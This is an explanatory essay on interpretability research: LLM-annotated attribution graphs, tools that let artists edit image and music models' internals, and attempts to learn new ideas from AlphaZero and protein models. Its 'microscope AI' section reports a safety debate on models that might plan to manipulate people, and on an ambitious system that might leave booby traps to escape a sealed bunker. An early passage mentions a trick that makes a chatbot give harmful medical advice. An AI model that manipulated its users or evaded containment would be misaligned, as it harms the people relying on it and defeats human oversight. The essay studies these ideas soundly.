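An attribution graph can contain hundreds of features, and someone has to group them under names such as "Texas" before the graph makes sense. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that this can take a researcher one to two hours. They had a language model do it for about 5 cents on a small graph and 60 cents on a larger one.

They tried their method on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, and it found the intermediate state or country in 97. Suppressing that group of features made the right answer less likely, and doubling its strength made the answer more likely. The method worked less well on arithmetic, where the labels were too coarse to capture what researchers already knew about the calculation.

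Patel and colleagues also compared their automatic groups with groups that people had made. In one test, another language model read a description of a group and picked which one of ten candidates belonged to it. It was right 81 percent of the time for automatic groups of about the usual size and 67 percent of the time for the human-made ones. The result shows that language models can use each other's labels, but people might have ranked the two sets differently.

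*ADAG* (2026) automates more of the process. One model proposes a label for each group of features, and another scores the label by using it to predict the group's activity. The system found groups of features responsible for a trick that gets a chatbot to give harmful medical advice. Tigges and colleagues went further by using agents that ran their own experiments on neurons before describing them.

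A few designers still build for human readers. MIT News' *3 Questions* (2026) introduces a display that shows ordinary users some of what is happening inside a chatbot before it produces any text. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a website that shows circuit graphs and other displays beside AI-written explanations. In a test with 18 computer science students, even the novices answered 95 percent of the questions correctly. Eidt and Feldhus took this as a sign that the explanations had helped, but nobody saw the graphs without the explanations, and scores that high may mean the questions were easy.

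To look for surprises, Patel and colleagues made graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia and had a language model rate how interesting each graph was, using criteria they had written. They looked at the top ten themselves and found two worth reporting. In one, the text said that a highway "begins to follow the North," and the model being studied continued with "Fork." Its features for rivers were already active, though the text hadn't mentioned water. When the researchers let the model keep writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River." Nobody looked at the other 990 graphs, so anything odd in them that the criteria didn't cover went unseen.

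## Did artists and designers get tools that work on a model's internals?

In 2017, Carter and Nielsen named wide use by creators as the long-term test of their program. A year later, in *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) made a painting tool that edits pictures by changing features inside an image generator. Suppressing features can remove the trees from in front of a church, much as suppressing a feature inside a language model can change its answer. Other tools followed, and some became popular with the public, but by 2026 the most popular tools had largely switched to written prompts and reference images.

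### Painting with neurons

Jun-Yan Zhu had also worked on the shoe tool, which searched for new latent variables after every stroke. The new tool, GAN Paint, changes activations in a hidden layer and keeps the latent variables fixed. The user picks "tree," "door" or "dome" from a list and paints on a picture of a building. Each stroke switches on 20 of the network's units in that part of the picture, and the later layers generate details such as leaves or hinges.

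Bau and colleagues first had to find the right units. They generated many pictures, used a second network to mark every tree, and compared the marked area with the area where each unit was highly active:

match = area in both ÷ area in either

If a unit is highly active over 100 pixels and the trees cover 120, with 80 in common, the two together cover 140 pixels, so the match is 80 ÷ 140, or about 0.57. A perfect match would be 1. One unit in a network that generates images of dining rooms scored 0.34 for tables, and it matched tables of many colors, materials and shapes.

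A unit could be active wherever there are trees without helping to draw them, so the researchers also switched units off and on. Bau, Zhu and colleagues reported in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) that setting 20 tree units to zero removed 53.3 percent of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Bau and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had already computed the hidden parts of the buildings. The later layers may also have filled the gaps with plausible wall.

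Some edits had little or no effect. Switching on door units over a window or a brick wall produced a door whose size and style suited the building, but switching them on in the sky or on a tree usually produced nothing. Later layers evidently suppress the misplaced door, though in 2018 Bau and colleagues could not say how. The tool therefore suited someone who wanted an ordinary church better than an artist who wanted a door in the sky. Edits meant to remove tables and chairs from conference rooms shrank them but seldom eliminated them.

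The method also helped researchers fix ugly flaws in the pictures. They took about ten minutes to find 20 units that caused such flaws. When they switched those units off, online workers judged the new version more realistic 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 49.9 percent for switching off 20 random units.

A 2019 version, GANpaint Studio, let people upload and edit their own photographs. MIT News reported that Bau saw the project as one of the first in which computer scientists could "paint with the neurons" of a network. The website for *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) still links to the original demo.

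In March 2019 the chip company Nvidia introduced GauGAN, which looks much like GAN Paint to a user. The World Economic Forum's *Amazing site uses AI to turn your scribbles into lovely landscapes* (2019) describes how people choose a label such as "water" or "mountain" as they would choose a color, and the system turns their scribbles into a landscape. But GauGAN's designers trained its network to take the painted labels as input, while GAN Paint changes the internals of a network that nobody had trained to take instructions. Most of the controls in later products are also inputs that the model was trained to accept.

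### Breeding pictures

The website Artbreeder brought latent space to the public. Joel Simon, an artist and tool designer, started it as GanBreeder in November 2018, according to Science Friday's *These Stunning Images Were Created Using The Forces Behind Evolution*. Users crossed existing pictures to make "children" and adjusted the pictures' "genes." Stochastic Labs, which supported the project, describes the genetic metaphor as a way to make ideas such as latent space accessible to non-experts.

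Crossing two pictures means choosing a point between their latent variables. If one variable is 0.8 in the first parent and −0.4 in the second, a child that takes three-quarters from the first gets 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5. The other variables combine in the same way. Artbreeder used two GANs, BigGAN and StyleGAN. BigGAN also takes a class vector, with a number for each ImageNet category, so a picture could be part beagle and part mosque. The user sees only pictures and sliders, but the sliders change the variables from which the network generates the picture.

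*Stylebreeder* (2024) reports that Artbreeder has more than 13 million users. Its dataset contains 6.8 million images made by 95,000 people between July 2022 and May 2024, so the 13 million probably includes everyone who ever signed up. Even 95,000 is a lot of people for an art tool that began as an experiment. But the images date from when the site was adopting prompts, and the figures don't show how many people had used the latent-space sliders.

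### Blending melodies

The closest counterpart in music came from Magenta, a Google group that develops AI tools for artists and musicians. Its MusicVAE is a variational autoencoder, like the font model, and the group recommended Carter and Nielsen's essay in its announcement.

A two-bar melody has 32 sixteenth-note steps. Each step can start one of 88 piano notes, release a note or do nothing. These 90 options give 90³², or about 3 × 10⁶², possible melodies, nearly all of which sound random. MusicVAE learned a latent space in which most points are plausible melodies and neighboring points sound alike.

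In a demonstration, Magenta turned a bassline into a melody by moving through a model's latent space. Each phrase along the way made musical sense, and some had notes that were in neither original. A simple program that picks some notes from each original produces in-between versions that work as neither a bassline nor a melody. Applying an attribute vector for the number of notes added arpeggios and other flourishes, not just repeated notes.

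Google teams built three browser tools on the model. Melody Mixer blends two short melodies, and Latent Loops offers a palette of melodies that the user can arrange into longer pieces. In Beat Blender, the user puts a drum pattern in each corner of a square and draws a path across it to make a beat that gradually changes. The designer of Latent Loops, a musician who had studied music theory for a long time, told Magenta's readers about being very skeptical at first of applying machine learning to music. The idea of a musical palette helped change the designer's mind. The team later made an installation in which visitors walked on a floor of melodies.

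Magenta's plug-ins, which run inside the software musicians already use, have been downloaded over a million times, according to Magenta's *Live Generative Music in your DAW*. The total includes Magenta Studio, which works on clips of notes, and DDSP-VST, which makes one instrument sound like another. DDSP-VST users supply a sound and don't explore a latent space, so the total overstates the audience for the kind of tools Carter and Nielsen described. The download count is still the best evidence that working musicians wanted something from this research. In 2026, Magenta's *Demos* page offers both plug-ins, and the page for Google's *Melody Mixer* remains online.

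### A palette of concepts

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, by Carter and colleagues, proposed a tool that would let a user dip a brush into a "tree" activation and paint with it. The user would fill a grid with activations from the atlas, and a program would then search for an image that produced them, much as feature visualization does. The network they used had been trained to classify images, not to generate them. They cited GAN Paint as the inspiration for the idea, and Bau was one of the paper's reviewers.

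In 2025, Goodfire built something very close to this, a tool called Paint With Ember. It gives the user a canvas connected to SDXL-Turbo, a model that generates images from text. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* lists Cammarata, who had given feedback on the atlas article, as first author.

The canvas acts on one layer, where SDXL-Turbo determines the overall composition. There, the image is a grid of 16 by 16 patches, each with a list of activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites those lists using 10,240 features, with an average of ten active in each patch. An image still has hundreds of active features, too many to paint with. Goodfire therefore groups them by non-negative matrix factorization, the method that divided the photograph of the puppy and kitten, and credits "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" for the idea. Three to eight groups usually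 work best, and users see each one as a named concept, such as "galloping horse."

Each concept has a mix of features and a strength in each patch, and the user can change both the mix and the strength. Painting sets the strength, erasing reduces it to zero, and dragging moves it to other patches. If the user changes the mix for "boat" to include less sailboat and more large ship, the boat changes in every patch where it appears.

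Grouping features improved quality as well as convenience. Only a mixture of features represented a cat's head, and when Goodfire painted with just the strongest one, the result was an odd creature.

Some features stood for actions. Painting "squaring up to fight" between two animals made them face each other and bare their teeth. Painting a feature for hands on a distressed face gave a monkey paws on its cheeks. Carter and colleagues had regretted that an atlas didn't help people think about new combinations. On this canvas, a user can make such combinations directly.

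Goodfire also published a map of all the features, laid out by UMAP with a picture for each. It made each picture by running the model with no prompt and one feature turned up, a technique that EPFL's *Unboxing SDXL Turbo* identifies as its own. Clicking some highlighted features opens the canvas with that feature ready to paint. The pictures can mislead here too, because some features mark only a position, such as the corners of the image, and their pictures and labels often made no sense.

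Goodfire mentions user testing but doesn't say how many people used the canvas. It also released the autoencoder, which others can build on even if the public version of the canvas closes.

### Why people type instead

Written prompts became the usual control in 2022, when several text-to-image systems reached the public within months of one another. The new models' training data had a lot to do with the change. Wexler's model was trained only on fonts, and the GAN behind the church pictures only on churches, so a few sliders or a dozen buttons could cover much of what either model could do. The new models were trained on enormous collections of captioned images on almost every subject. Nobody could make a slider for each thing these models could draw, but users already had words for most of them, and the models had learned from the captions to respond to those words.

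Diffusion models, which replaced GANs, also worked differently. A GAN turns a short list of latent variables into a picture in one pass, while a diffusion model starts with a large grid of random noise and removes the noise in steps. Changing the starting noise changes the picture, but the noise has no obvious direction for "bolder" or "older." The prompt affects every step. The canvas and *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) both showed that diffusion models do have meaningful features in their hidden layers, but researchers found them only after the prompt box was widespread.

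Even the prompt comes with a slider. Many systems let users set the guidance scale, which controls how closely the image follows the words. At each step, the model predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the program combines the two:

prediction = *u* + *s* × (*t* − *u*)

Here *u* is the prediction without the prompt, *t* is the prediction with it, and *s* is the scale. If *u* is 2.0 for some pixel, *t* is 2.2 and *s* is 7, the result is 3.4. As with the bolding vector, the program exaggerates a difference, but this difference is between two outputs of the model, so the user never manipulates a hidden layer.

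Companies also had business reasons to prefer prompts. The models behind creative software change often. Adobe's *Generative AI model retirement* (2026) lists Google's Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 among the models the company was withdrawing from its products that June. A prompt written for one model usually works, more or less, on the next, but a brush built on feature 7446 of SDXL-Turbo works only on that model. A company that rents another company's model over the internet also normally receives finished pictures and has no access to the activations.

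Prompts are poor at making small changes. A slightly different wording can alter the whole picture, and it is hard to describe exactly how steeply a roof should slope. Goodfire's testers had trouble when a prompt conflicted with a painted canvas, so the company restricted the prompt to setting the style.

### The controls that survived

Artbreeder now runs on diffusion models. In May 2024 it introduced Composer, in which users choose some images for style and others for content or composition. That September, it let them paint an image onto a region of the canvas. By June 2025 they could select an area and describe what should go there, or ask in words for a change. Artbreeder's *Announcing Mixer 2* (March 2026) introduces a tool that takes up to four images and some text and returns several ideas, each with an AI-written prompt. Artbreeder once mixed pictures by doing arithmetic on latent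 variables, but Mixer 2 does it through language.

Photoshop's Generative Fill, which Adobe introduced in 2023, similarly takes a selected region and a written description. In all these cases, the user gives the model more inputs but doesn't manipulate its hidden layers.

Magenta's newest tool, RealTime 2, is a partial exception. This open model, released in June 2026, generates music continuously on a laptop. Musicians control it with notes, text or recorded sound. They can also blend any two prompts smoothly, and Magenta describes using a controller or a camera to "steer through latent space." For the first version, Magenta trained a separate model that places music and text in one shared space. Blending prompts in such a space is much like blending melodies in MusicVAE, except that the resulting point is an instruction to the generator, which still composes the music.

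| Tool | What the user handles | What changes | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN Paint (2018) | A brush for trees, doors and domes | Activations of 20 units where the user paints | Website links to the demo |
| Artbreeder, early version | Parent images and "genes" | Latent variables and class vector | Replaced by diffusion tools |
| Artbreeder, current version | Reference images, regions and prompts | Inputs | Running |
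| MusicVAE tools (2018) | Melodies and drum patterns to blend | Latent variables | Melody Mixer page online |
| Paint With Ember (2025) | A brush for concepts, and their recipes | Feature strengths in one hidden layer | Announcement and open autoencoder online |
| Magenta RealTime 2 (2026) | Notes, text, sound and gestures | Inputs, including blends of prompts | Available |

Artists and designers did get tools that work on a model's internals, but the tools with large audiences worked mainly on latent variables, and the most direct ones remained demonstrations. Reference images and regions give people some of the visual control that Carter and Nielsen wanted. A user can point at part of a picture instead of describing it, and no one has to understand the model for this to work.

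### Can such tools make anything new?

Victor had objected that the shoe tool restricted people to natural-looking images, and Carter and Nielsen had wondered whether this would limit people to clichés. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, they responded by distinguishing two modes of creativity, though they admitted that real work doesn't divide neatly between them. In the first, craftspeople mostly recombine the best existing practices, as a type designer does on an ordinary job. In the second, artists such as Monet and Picasso break the existing principles of painting and develop new ones. Carter and Nielsen thought generative interfaces were promising for the first mode but were much less certain about the second.

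A GAN learns to imitate its training examples. A perfectly trained one would generate each kind of picture as often as it occurs in those examples. It would never produce a picture based on a new principle, because such a picture looks like nothing in the examples.

The argument is right about new principles but weaker on clichés. A perfect GAN would also produce the strange pictures in its training data, as rarely as they appear there, and a user could search for them. Carter and Nielsen suggested adding controls that deliberately lead to less probable images or out of the latent space. They also noted that Mario Klingemann and Mike Tyka were making interesting art with imperfect GANs, and that bad GANs might suit artists better than ideal ones.

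Carter and Nielsen hoped for more from future models. Just as physicists had predicted Bose-Einstein condensation, someone exploring a model trained only on paintings from before cubism might discover cubism, if the model had learned strong enough abstractions. They said this was beyond the models of 2017. Current image generators can't test the idea by producing cubist portraits, because their training data already includes many of them. A fair test would need a model trained only on data from before cubism, and someone who could recognize a new principle without knowing what to look for.

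Their counterexample to the charge of cliché was pix2pix, a system by Phillip Isola and colleagues that learns from pairs of images, such as a photograph of a cat and the outlines taken from it. It then turns new outlines into a cat, even if the drawing is a spiral or, as some people tried, a loaf of bread. Affine Layer's *Image-to-Image Demo* warns that drawing a shoe in the handbag version gives "a very oddly textured shoe."

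Pix2pix has no latent space to confine users to natural images. When a user's outline resembles nothing in its training data, the network can only apply its learned rules to a shape they don't fit. Carter and Nielsen say the surprise comes from combining those rules with a person's strange request, though they didn't consider the result equal to Picasso's work.

The example answers a narrow version of the objection by showing that a system trained only on ordinary cats can produce an extraordinary one. It does little to defend the font tool, which depended on a latent space, because pix2pix produces such images by working without one. The example does apply to later systems, where a person can type an unusual prompt in seconds and so also request something unlike anything in the training data.

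### What people make when they share a model

People may not use a tool to make something new, even if it can. Most experiments on AI and creative diversity test text assistants, so they provide only indirect evidence about interfaces to a model's internals. In the best-known one, from 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, especially those by people who were less creative to begin with, but those stories were also more alike. The writers could use or ignore the model's ideas but had no controls for steering it, so the experiment tested something closer to a system that supplies answers than to a font slider.

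*Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026), a study of Artbreeder, comes closer to the tools in Carter and Nielsen's essay. Simon founded Artbreeder, and Nusz works at the company behind it. The study covers 130,882 images from 368 of the site's daily "remix parties," held between April 2024 and May 2025. Each party starts from a single image, and anyone can remix any picture in it, following instructions to "keep some aspect of the original while adding your own twist." Participants used the site's newer tools, which combine images and prompts as inputs.

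The researchers used a version of CLIP to turn each picture into 1,024 numbers. They trained a second model on pictures from half of the parties to estimate how common any picture was, then used it to score the novelty of pictures from the other half. A picture counted as novel if it was improbable, regardless of its quality. They measured complexity by counting the separate regions that a program found in each picture.

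Youngblood and colleagues report that pictures became simpler and less novel as a party went on, and drifted toward a few favorite themes, such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture, which they identified by eye. The measured decline was very small. Novelty and complexity each fell by about a hundredth of a standard deviation for every standard deviation of time, after allowing for the pictures that people had started from. They also write in their summary that both fall as more remixes separate an image from the first one, but their estimates show no clear change in novelty and a slight rise in complexity. A child picture kept less than half of any difference in its parent's novelty or complexity, which would limit how much small losses could add up over many remixes.

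AI may not be the main cause of the drift. Languages, writing systems and songs also become simpler as people learn them from one another, and the study had no comparison group that remixed pictures by hand.

A picture one standard deviation more novel than average drew about 4 percent more likes but 1 percent fewer remixes. One that was one standard deviation more complex drew about 7 percent fewer remixes. Youngblood and colleagues compare this preference for remixing simpler pictures to hip-hop, where producers often sample plain drum breaks because they are easy to change. Their model explained only 9 percent of the variation in how often people remixed a picture.

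The strongest predictor of a novel picture was a novel parent, followed by an unusual prompt. Mixing more pictures together made the result less novel, though having very different parents made it slightly more novel. One would expect this if blending pulls pictures toward the average and much of the novelty comes from what a person asks for, as it did with the spiral cat.

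## Has anyone learned something new by looking inside a model?

People could use a tool like Artbreeder to make pictures without knowing what its model had learned. Olah had wanted to know what models learn since 2015, when he compared networks to telescopes. If a model predicts something well, it may have learned facts or ideas that people lack, and someone who looked inside might learn them too. By late 2026, the best evidence that this can happen came from chess, where four grandmasters got better at finding a program's moves after studying puzzles that researchers had chosen using its internal representations. Researchers who looked inside models of biology had mostly found facts that biologists already knew. They had also made many proposals that nobody had confirmed in a laboratory.

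### Microscopes instead of agents

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave the fullest early description of this idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.) The November post describes what he learned from long exchanges with Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation, but Olah replied beneath it that he found it "pretty accurate."

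Under the proposal known as microscope AI, developers train a model to predict a large body of data. Researchers then use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned. People act on what the researchers find, and the model takes no actions of its own.

Olah liked to explain the difference with Google Translate. Someone who uses it to translate a sentence learns little about either language. But the system must have learned a great deal about how languages work to translate at all. A microscope would be an interface to that knowledge. A linguist might use it to find out which languages the model treats alike when a speaker is being polite. In Nielsen's terms, using the system to translate is cognitive outsourcing, while studying what it has learned could lead to cognitive transformation.

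In the comments on evhub's post, Olah wrote that much of what seemed new in his views came from a community loosely gathered around Distill. He said that Carter and Nielsen's thinking had deeply influenced the idea of microscope AI, and that Nick Cammarata had coined the term.

Olah gave Hubinger a list of four uses of interpretability in order of importance, with microscopes last. The other three were checking models for faults before release, designing them deliberately instead of by trial and error, and giving them feedback on their reasoning.

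### Would a microscope be safer?

According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, people who worried about AI talked a lot about avoiding a race to the bottom, but seemed to have accepted that someone had to build agents, which are systems that act on their own. Olah pointed out that no one has to build them. If a model is valuable for what people can learn by looking inside it, they can benefit from its knowledge without letting it act.

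Steven Byrnes thought the important feature was that such a system doesn't model the consequences of its own outputs. A system that never predicts how people will respond to its outputs can't plan to manipulate them. An agent can't have this safeguard, because even a robot that vacuums a floor has to predict what its motors will do. A question-answering system may or may not have it. Another participant, Gurkenglas, added that developers have to give a question-answering system some incentive to be useful, whereas a microscope only has to form an internal model that people then read.

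A commenter called Ofer objected that developers have to train a microscope too. A network that learns by predicting the next word is also trained to give good answers, and it becomes a microscope only through how people use it afterward, so the plan is no safer than the training. Olah replied that the risk depends on the kind of training. He thought reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, could go wrong in many more ways than learning from a fixed dataset.

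Byrnes considered it an open question whether a powerful microscope could be trained safely, though he was generally optimistic. He had once half-joked about training the model on an encrypted computer in an underground bunker, cutting the power, and then digging up the computer to inspect the model. He noted that even then an ambitious system might leave booby traps on the hard drive. Gurkenglas suggested training the system on an abstract game and giving it no information about the universe. Byrnes replied that this might be safer but would make the system much less useful, since it wouldn't understand what causes Alzheimer's disease.

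Hubinger reports that Olah generally agreed microscopes were unlikely to keep up with agents. A company whose AI can act has a clear advantage over one whose researchers must study the AI and then act for it. Olah was therefore mostly betting on the other three uses, though he still had some hope that the field might turn toward understanding its models. Hubinger thought that a group with a strong lead over its rivals might be able to keep using microscopes for a long time.

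### From crisp concepts to alien ones

Looking inside a model is useful only if people can understand what they see. Olah expected models to be easier or harder to understand depending on how capable they were, and drew a curve to show the relationship.

Very simple models, such as one that fits a straight line to data, are easy to interpret. Somewhat more capable models are harder. Olah thought this was because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, and so rely on confused ones. He thought the concepts become crisper as capability rises further, and his evidence was that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and less accurate image network. He guessed that models would keep getting easier to interpret until they reached roughly human performance, then get harder again as their concepts, though still crisp, became more alien to people.

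Ofer asked where DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero would fall on the curve. Olah said he could only speculate, but that it must have abstractions that human players neither have nor anticipate. He hoped people could still grasp them with effort. He expected the abstractions on the downward part of the curve to be extremely useful to anyone who can internalize them, but to take more and more work to understand. Hubinger suspected that this decline applies to people working unaided, and that people with AI assistance might not face it.

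Two image networks are weak evidence for a curve that covers every level of capability. None of the larger networks that Zimmermann and colleagues tested was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, so the rising part may stop early or may not exist. The falling part has some support. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human ideas such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy, but in the deeper layers this fell to between 50 and 65 percent. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper representations as alien, but a deep layer might also drop a familiar concept because it is no longer useful for choosing a move. The study also compares layers in one network, while Olah's curve compares whole models.

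Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post about a year after it appeared, raised a different difficulty, which was that a model could use ordinary concepts that nobody can recover. He pointed out that neuroscientists can't identify people's concepts from the wiring of a brain, even when other people easily understand those concepts. He also doubted that Olah's team could keep inspecting neurons and weights by hand as models grew.

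Filan proposed the game of Go as a test. Go programs' moves and estimates of winning chances had already changed how people played. But as far as he knew, no one had learned anything new about Go by looking inside a program. He couldn't tell whether the idea had failed or hardly anyone had tried it.

### Finding ideas in AlphaZero

The first serious attempt involved chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and became stronger than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and its search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations.

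In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, began by looking for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's internal representations. They found many close matches, which is remarkable because AlphaZero had rediscovered these concepts without ever seeing a human game. But this search could only find concepts that people already had.

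In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that were new to people. They first checked whether any were likely to exist. They ran thousands of positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The positions themselves were about equally varied, at 728 and 730, so the difference seemed to come from how the network represented them. The researchers treated the count only as a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

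They defined a concept as a direction in a layer's activations that helps explain a plan. To find one, they started from a position where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. An idea that separates them probably developed late in training. They then took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred, along with several worse ones that its search had considered, and looked for a list of weights *v* such that

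*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) for every move *t*

Here *z*⁺(*t*) is the list of activations after move *t* of the preferred line, and *z*⁻(*t*) is the list for a worse line. Among the weights that meet these conditions, the program chooses those with the smallest total size, so most of them are zero.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. After the first move, their activations are 5 and 2 in the preferred line and 3 and 4 in the worse one. After the second move, they are 6 and 1 in the preferred line and 4 and 1 in the worse one. A direction that uses only the first neuron favors the preferred line both times, by 5 to 3 and by 6 to 4. A direction that uses only the second neuron favors the worse line after the first move, by 4 to 2. The program would therefore select the first neuron. Schut and colleagues also reversed the conditions to find plans that work by preventing something.

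### Filtering out the useless and the familiar

This procedure produces many directions, some of which apply to only one position or stand for something every player knows. Schut and colleagues removed most of them with two tests.

The researchers first tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. They collected positions in which the same direction explained AlphaZero's choice, and called them prototypes. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on the best move in fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

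Students that studied prototypes improved much faster than those that studied random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training. This step discarded 97.6 percent of the candidates.

The second test was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the better reconstruction, no matter how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining directions, so fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates survived both tests.

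An idea counts as novel here if it is less visible in AlphaZero's network's representations of grandmasters' games. An idea that strong players know about but seldom get to use might therefore also count as novel.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues never named or described a concept to the grandmasters. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

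| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined share of puzzles solved rose from a quarter to nearly half. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

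In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose to put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black to drive it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The detour matters a few moves later, when White gives up the queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together. White comes out ahead because the pawn's advance has weakened the black king's defenses. If the pawn had not advanced, White would be losing. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's lines and two of the four afterward.

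Schut and colleagues argued that the novelty lay in how AlphaZero combined old ideas, such as provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, against the usual priorities of material and king safety. They could describe the concept only loosely, and admitted that it might not be clear what its examples had in common. When they compared the concept's direction with those of known concepts, they found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces.

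Victor complained that the font tool applied a principle without teaching it to anyone. This study comes much closer to his standard, because the researchers tested how well people solved new puzzles without the program's help. The researchers didn't state the principle, but grandmasters are used to learning from well-chosen examples.

The study is very small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They report that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept is statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each of the 13 concepts counts as one observation, the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the result is probably less certain than it looks. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance.

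Another possibility is that the grandmasters learned something more general, and that seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may have led them to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues thought this less likely for players this strong, who routinely search for moves that aren't obvious, but they couldn't rule it out. The grandmaster study had no comparison group to help settle this, whereas some of the student networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. If another group of strong players had studied random positions with AlphaZero's solutions and improved just as much, looking inside the program would have added nothing to what people learned.

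The grandmasters saw positions and moves, which any user of a chess program can get. AlphaZero's internal representations determined which positions to show and which ones belonged together. This is a modest use of interpretability, but it may be a useful one, because AlphaZero can produce far more good moves than a person has time to study.

### What protein models know

Few of the claims that researchers have drawn from biological models have been tested in a laboratory. Claims about living things need such tests, whereas a chess player can check an idea by playing it out on the board.

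Proteins are chains of building blocks called amino acids. A protein language model learns from millions of natural chains by predicting hidden amino acids. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of one such model, ESM-2. In each layer, up to 2,548 features matched concepts in Swiss-Prot, a reviewed database of proteins, compared with at most 46 single neurons. The concepts included sites where proteins bind to other molecules and recurring structural patterns. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights, the matches disappeared, so they came from what the model had learned.

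The number of matches depends on how one counts. One feature activates at two positions in a region several hundred amino acids long, and only in proteins of the right family. Simon and Zou scored features by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fall inside the labeled region, and here it was 1. Recall is normally the share of the region's amino acids that the feature covers. That share was 0.011, which would give a score of about 0.02. Simon and Zou instead counted a region as found if the feature activated anywhere in it, which raised both recall and the score to 1. This is reasonable for a feature that marks a key spot, but it makes a match easier to get.

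All of this was already known. Some of the apparent errors were more interesting because they turned out to be gaps in Swiss-Prot. One feature activated on a pattern called a Nudix box in a protein that Swiss-Prot had not labeled as having one. A second database, InterPro, confirmed that the protein does contain one, so the finding was not new to biology. Another feature suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind to a sugar compound and to magnesium. That would be new, but Simon and Zou said it needed further validation.

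Fewer than a fifth of the features matched anything in Swiss-Prot. The rest could include patterns that no biologist has noticed. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) likewise offers features from protein models as a source of hypotheses. But the unmatched features could also include patterns with no biological importance.

Biologists would like help identifying functional motifs, which are short stretches of amino acids with a particular job. Identifying one takes so much laboratory work that one leading database contains only about 350. In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) modified a sparse autoencoder to favor features that activate on neighboring amino acids together. They tested it on 270 known motifs, choosing the best feature for each. For the typical motif, that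 feature was more active on an amino acid inside the motif than on one outside it 88 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

Hou and colleagues found 6,421 features that activate on short, coherent stretches of proteins, many times the number of known motifs. But about 400 features in the whole set respond almost entirely to a single type of amino acid, and others largely duplicate one another. They also used features to propose more stable proteins, but evaluated the designs only on a computer.

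### A virus detector inside a genome model

The largest models of this kind process DNA. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes one of them, which was trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA. Goodfire and the Arc Institute, a research organization, trained a sparse autoencoder on one of Evo 2's layers and compared the resulting features with known biology. One feature, number 19,746, seemed to detect prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's.

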